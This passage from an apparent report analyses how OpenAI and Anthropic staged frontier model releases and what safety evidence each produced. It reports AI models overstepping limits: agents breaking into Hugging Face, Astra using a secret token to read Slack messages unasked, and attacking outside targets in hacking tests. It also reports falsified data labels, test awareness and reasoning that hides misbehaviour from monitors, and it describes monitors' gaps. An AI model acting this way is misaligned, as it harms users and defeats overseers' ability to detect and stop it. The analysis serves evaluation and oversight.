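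OpenAI's next release was more explicitly intended for learning, although the company hadn't chosen the timing. On June 26, two weeks after the order against Anthropic, it offered the GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) explains that the US government had asked for the limited release. The Next Web (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that officials approved access one customer at a time. OpenAI objected to making this the normal procedure because it kept good tools from people who needed them.

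OpenAI nevertheless said it hoped to learn whether the safeguards would limit misuse and whether legitimate users could still finish their work without too many blocks and delays. The preview was well suited to the second question, because trusted partners do a lot of legitimate work and can report when a safeguard gets in the way. But partners vetted by both a company and a government are unlikely to attempt much misuse, so the preview was a poor test of whether the safeguards would limit it. OpenAI relied on other methods to test that, including more than 700,000 GPU-hours of automated attacks.

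Techopedia's *U.S. Government Had to Sign Off Before OpenAI Shipped GPT-5.6* reports that OpenAI released the model to the public on July 9, after the government signed off. The preview had lasted 13 days. OpenAI's announcement of the preview didn't set an acceptable rate of wrongly blocked requests, so outsiders can't tell whether the preview passed.

### Why OpenAI delayed Astra

OpenAI released its next major model, GPT-6 Astra, later than planned because of evidence about safety. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company paused some training, including some for Astra, for two weeks. It did not restart one large training run until August 28. By then it had also concluded that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability. OpenAI used the delay to isolate its training systems better, make Astra refuse harmful requests more reliably and build more monitoring.

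The evidence changed the company's plans, as evidence from a good pilot should. But it came from an accident in a test of other models, and Astra had played no part in the break-in.

OpenAI then ran something closer to a pilot inside the company. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes new alignment tests that the model had to pass before staff could use it as a coding agent, followed by a period of restricted use. A monitor watched all of Astra's work with tools and alerted people who could stop it. OpenAI says this experience shaped the safeguards for customers, above all a similar monitor that checks the model's reasoning and actions and can pause a task. It doesn't say how many staff took part, how long the restricted period lasted or how often anyone stopped a task.

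The external monitor works alongside the agent, so a harmful action can finish before the monitor reacts. With some kinds of API request, the monitor also can't connect the steps of a task or pause the task automatically.

### The simulation on 54,218 coding tasks

The most detailed published evidence about Astra's likely behaviour came from Deployment Simulation, the replay method described earlier. OpenAI had Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, redo the last turn of 54,218 past coding tasks by its own staff. An AI monitor then graded the models' behaviour from 0 to 4. Grade 3 is for behaviour that a reasonable user probably wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting files from cloud storage without asking.

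| Result | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks flagged at grade 3 or above | 73 (0.135%) | 34 (0.063%) |
| Tasks flagged at grade 1 or 2 | 19.46% | 13.62% |
| Tasks in which the model's reasoning showed awareness of a test | 2.8% | 9.6% |

The 53% fall in serious flags is too large to be due to chance. If the flags are independent, the true reduction is plausibly between 30% and 69%. However, Astra was flagged more often for searching for passwords and other credentials. In one serious case, a user asked it to find out why a service was sending duplicate notifications. Without asking, Astra took the secret access token from the service's settings and used it to read Slack messages.

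The monitor reads the model's written reasoning, which weakens the comparison. In other tests, OpenAI found that Astra controls that reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol did and is less likely to write down anything incriminating. Some of the fall could therefore be because the monitor missed more of Astra's misbehaviour. If it had caught 90% of GPT-5.6 Sol's serious misbehaviour but only 60% of Astra's (invented figures), the true counts would be about 81 and 57, a 30% reduction.

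Astra also recognised more of the tasks as tests. OpenAI repeated the comparison without the tasks that either model's reasoning identified as tests, and Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. This is reassuring only if the models' reasoning usually shows when they recognise a test, and the research on evaluation awareness described earlier suggests that it often may not.

OpenAI presents the simulation mainly as evidence about use by its own staff, because customers do different things. So the result was good evidence for deciding whether to let more employees use Astra, but weaker evidence for deciding whether to sell it.

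A LessWrong post, *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, objects more broadly that Astra improved most in tests resembling the Hugging Face incident, such as the one with decoys, and only two- or threefold in more realistic office tasks. That is correct for the set-up that customers normally get, which includes instructions about when to ask for approval. There the rate of bad outcomes fell from 8.0% to 3.0%. Without those instructions it fell from 18.8% to 3.4%, more than fivefold. In response to the suspicion that it trained Astra for such tests, OpenAI says it built no training exercises around the decoy test, though it did penalise cheating in other tasks. The pattern is still a reason to expect smaller gains in ordinary use than in the tests where Astra improved most.

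Outside testers were cautious too. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, had three days to test a nearly finished version. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra's reasoning mentioned being tested in at least 41% of Apollo's samples, and Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way. The UK's AI Security Institute put Astra in simulated hacking contests that were very hard to win. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the rules didn't say whether the internet was off limits, and in 2 of 500 when the rules were more explicit. Astra couldn't reach any real targets and often considered that it might be in a simulation, so the institute doesn't yet know how far these results apply to real work.

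### Who received Astra first

OpenAI released Astra on September 3 to a limited set of organisations in Daybreak, its programme for cyber defenders. Paying ChatGPT users and outside developers were to get access "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). In companies with an enterprise plan, Astra stayed off until an administrator enabled it.

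Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) describes the first step as a chance for businesses to fix their vulnerabilities. A few days is very little time to do that. Researchers who find a software flaw have traditionally waited 90 days before disclosing it, and even Anthropic's partners had only nine weeks between Mythos Preview and Fable 5. The first Daybreak organisations also got Astra with its full safeguards on, so it would review code and write patches but not demonstrate how to exploit a flaw (OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*). Daybreak Blue, the more permissive access that defenders wanted, was to come after a small group of testers had tried it.

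In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 92% of requests to demonstrate an exploit with Daybreak Blue, compared with 2.4% under the standard safeguards. Even with Daybreak Blue, it completed only 3.5% of a set of arbitrary hacking requests outside the programme's purpose. A stolen Daybreak Blue account would therefore be valuable, and OpenAI requires individual members to turn on extra account security.

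A few days of use by a few organisations could reveal an obvious fault, but little about rare failures or patient attackers. The main safety evidence for Astra came from the laboratory and from OpenAI's own staff. The order in which customers got access mattered more for protection than for gathering evidence.

OpenAI also released the strongest model of the generation before the cheaper ones. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna came out on September 22, with the safeguards it had already used for the GPT-5.6 models. Anthropic had done the reverse when it tried its safeguards on Opus 4.7 before Fable 5. In November OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 versions of Astra and Sol together. A company that launches two models on the same day can't apply lessons from one release to the other, so it has to rely on tests and on experience with earlier models.

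### Google

Google took part in Anthropic's release sequence, first as a Glasswing partner with early access to Mythos Preview and later as one of the companies drafting the scale for jailbreaks. Neither those roles nor the documents from Anthropic and OpenAI show who received Google's own Gemini 4 models first or why, so they are no basis for ranking Google above or below the other two companies.

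### Four reasons to let some people in first

A company may limit early access to protect people from misuse, to give defenders time to prepare, to ration computing capacity or to gather evidence. Several of these reasons can apply to one release, and the best way to tell them apart is to look at what ends the restriction.

A restriction meant for protection, as with Mythos 5 and Daybreak Blue, should last until the safeguards are good enough, and some of their restrictions may be permanent. If the aim is to give defenders time, the restriction should last until they have repaired the most dangerous flaws. Mythos Preview is the best example of this, although Anthropic released Fable 5 while verifying and patching flaws were still the bottleneck. Anthropic justified that release by saying that safeguards would keep attackers from using Fable 5's hacking abilities.

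A restriction caused by limited capacity ends when the company has more computers, as with Fable 5 in Anthropic's subscriptions. OpenAI also planned to limit an especially fast version of GPT-5.6 Sol to selected customers while it expanded capacity. A developer can still learn from such a release, but it hasn't chosen the users for what their use would reveal. Admitting more people later shows only that the company has the capacity to serve them.

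If a company restricts a model's release to gather evidence about safety, it should lift the restriction once the evidence answers its question. The Opus 4.7 release comes closest to this approach, even though the model was available to everyone, because Anthropic held back a different model while it learned from Opus 4.7. The GPT-5.6 preview was also meant to answer a question, but when it ended depended on the government as well as on the answer.

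### What outsiders could check

None of the companies publicly compared a numerical forecast made at launch with later real use. OpenAI's simulation of Astra came closest. It gave exact rates on launch day, and OpenAI could later have published the rates that its monitor found among staff or customers. The company kept a dated list of changes to the system card, which is good practice, and corrected some health scores in the card, but none of the changes listed up to September 29 added the real rates.

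Neither Anthropic's launch announcement for Fable 5 nor OpenAI's for Astra gave a stopping rule, such as a number of confirmed incidents after which the company would withdraw the model. OpenAI did have a monitor that can pause individual tasks, and it required Astra to pass a test before internal use. After the suspension, Anthropic promised to begin work on a remedy immediately whenever it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe kind, without specifying when it would withdraw the model.

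Outsiders checked some results, mostly before release. The UK institute, Apollo and several private firms tested Astra, and the UK institute, US government testers and bounty hunters tested Fable 5's safeguards. They had only the access and time the developers gave them, and the public often learns their findings from the developers. Outsiders have a harder time verifying what happened after release. For example, nobody outside Anthropic can recalculate the fallback rate. The flaws found with Mythos Preview are a partial exception, because other engineers can examine each one once its discoverers publish it.

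Even the published figures can be hard to reconcile. In the first three days of September, OpenAI gave the share of decoy tests in which GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved as 56%, 55.4% and 48%. Different settings may explain the variation, and Astra's figure was zero each time. But an outsider trying to repeat the test wouldn't know which of Sol's figures to compare their result with.

| Release | What the company wanted to learn | Who bore the risk | What it reported | What changed | Other motives |
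|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview (April) | How defenders could use such a model | About 50 organisations, later about 200, and people who rely on their software | More than 10,000 severe flaws found | More help with patching, and partners from more industries | A head start for defenders, and protection from misuse |
| Opus 4.7 (April) | How new hacking safeguards work in real use | The public | No figures from real use in the Fable 5 announcement | Anthropic extended its classifiers for Fable 5 | Ordinary sales |
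| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (June and July) | How to make strict safeguards more precise | The public, and vetted defenders for Mythos 5 | Fallback in under 5% of sessions, and no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours of bounty testing | A 19-day suspension of Fable 5, then a classifier with more false alarms | Sales, and limited computing capacity |
| GPT-5.6 (June and July) | Whether safeguards limit misuse without stopping legitimate work | Selected partners, then the public | No target for wrongly blocked requests in the preview announcement | General release after 13 days | A request from the US government |
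| GPT-6 Astra (September) | Whether the model oversteps its instructions less than GPT-5.6 Sol, mostly tested before release | OpenAI's staff, then Daybreak organisations, then paying users | 34 serious flags in 54,218 simulated tasks, against 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI extended its internal monitoring to customers | Protection from misuse, and competition with Anthropic |
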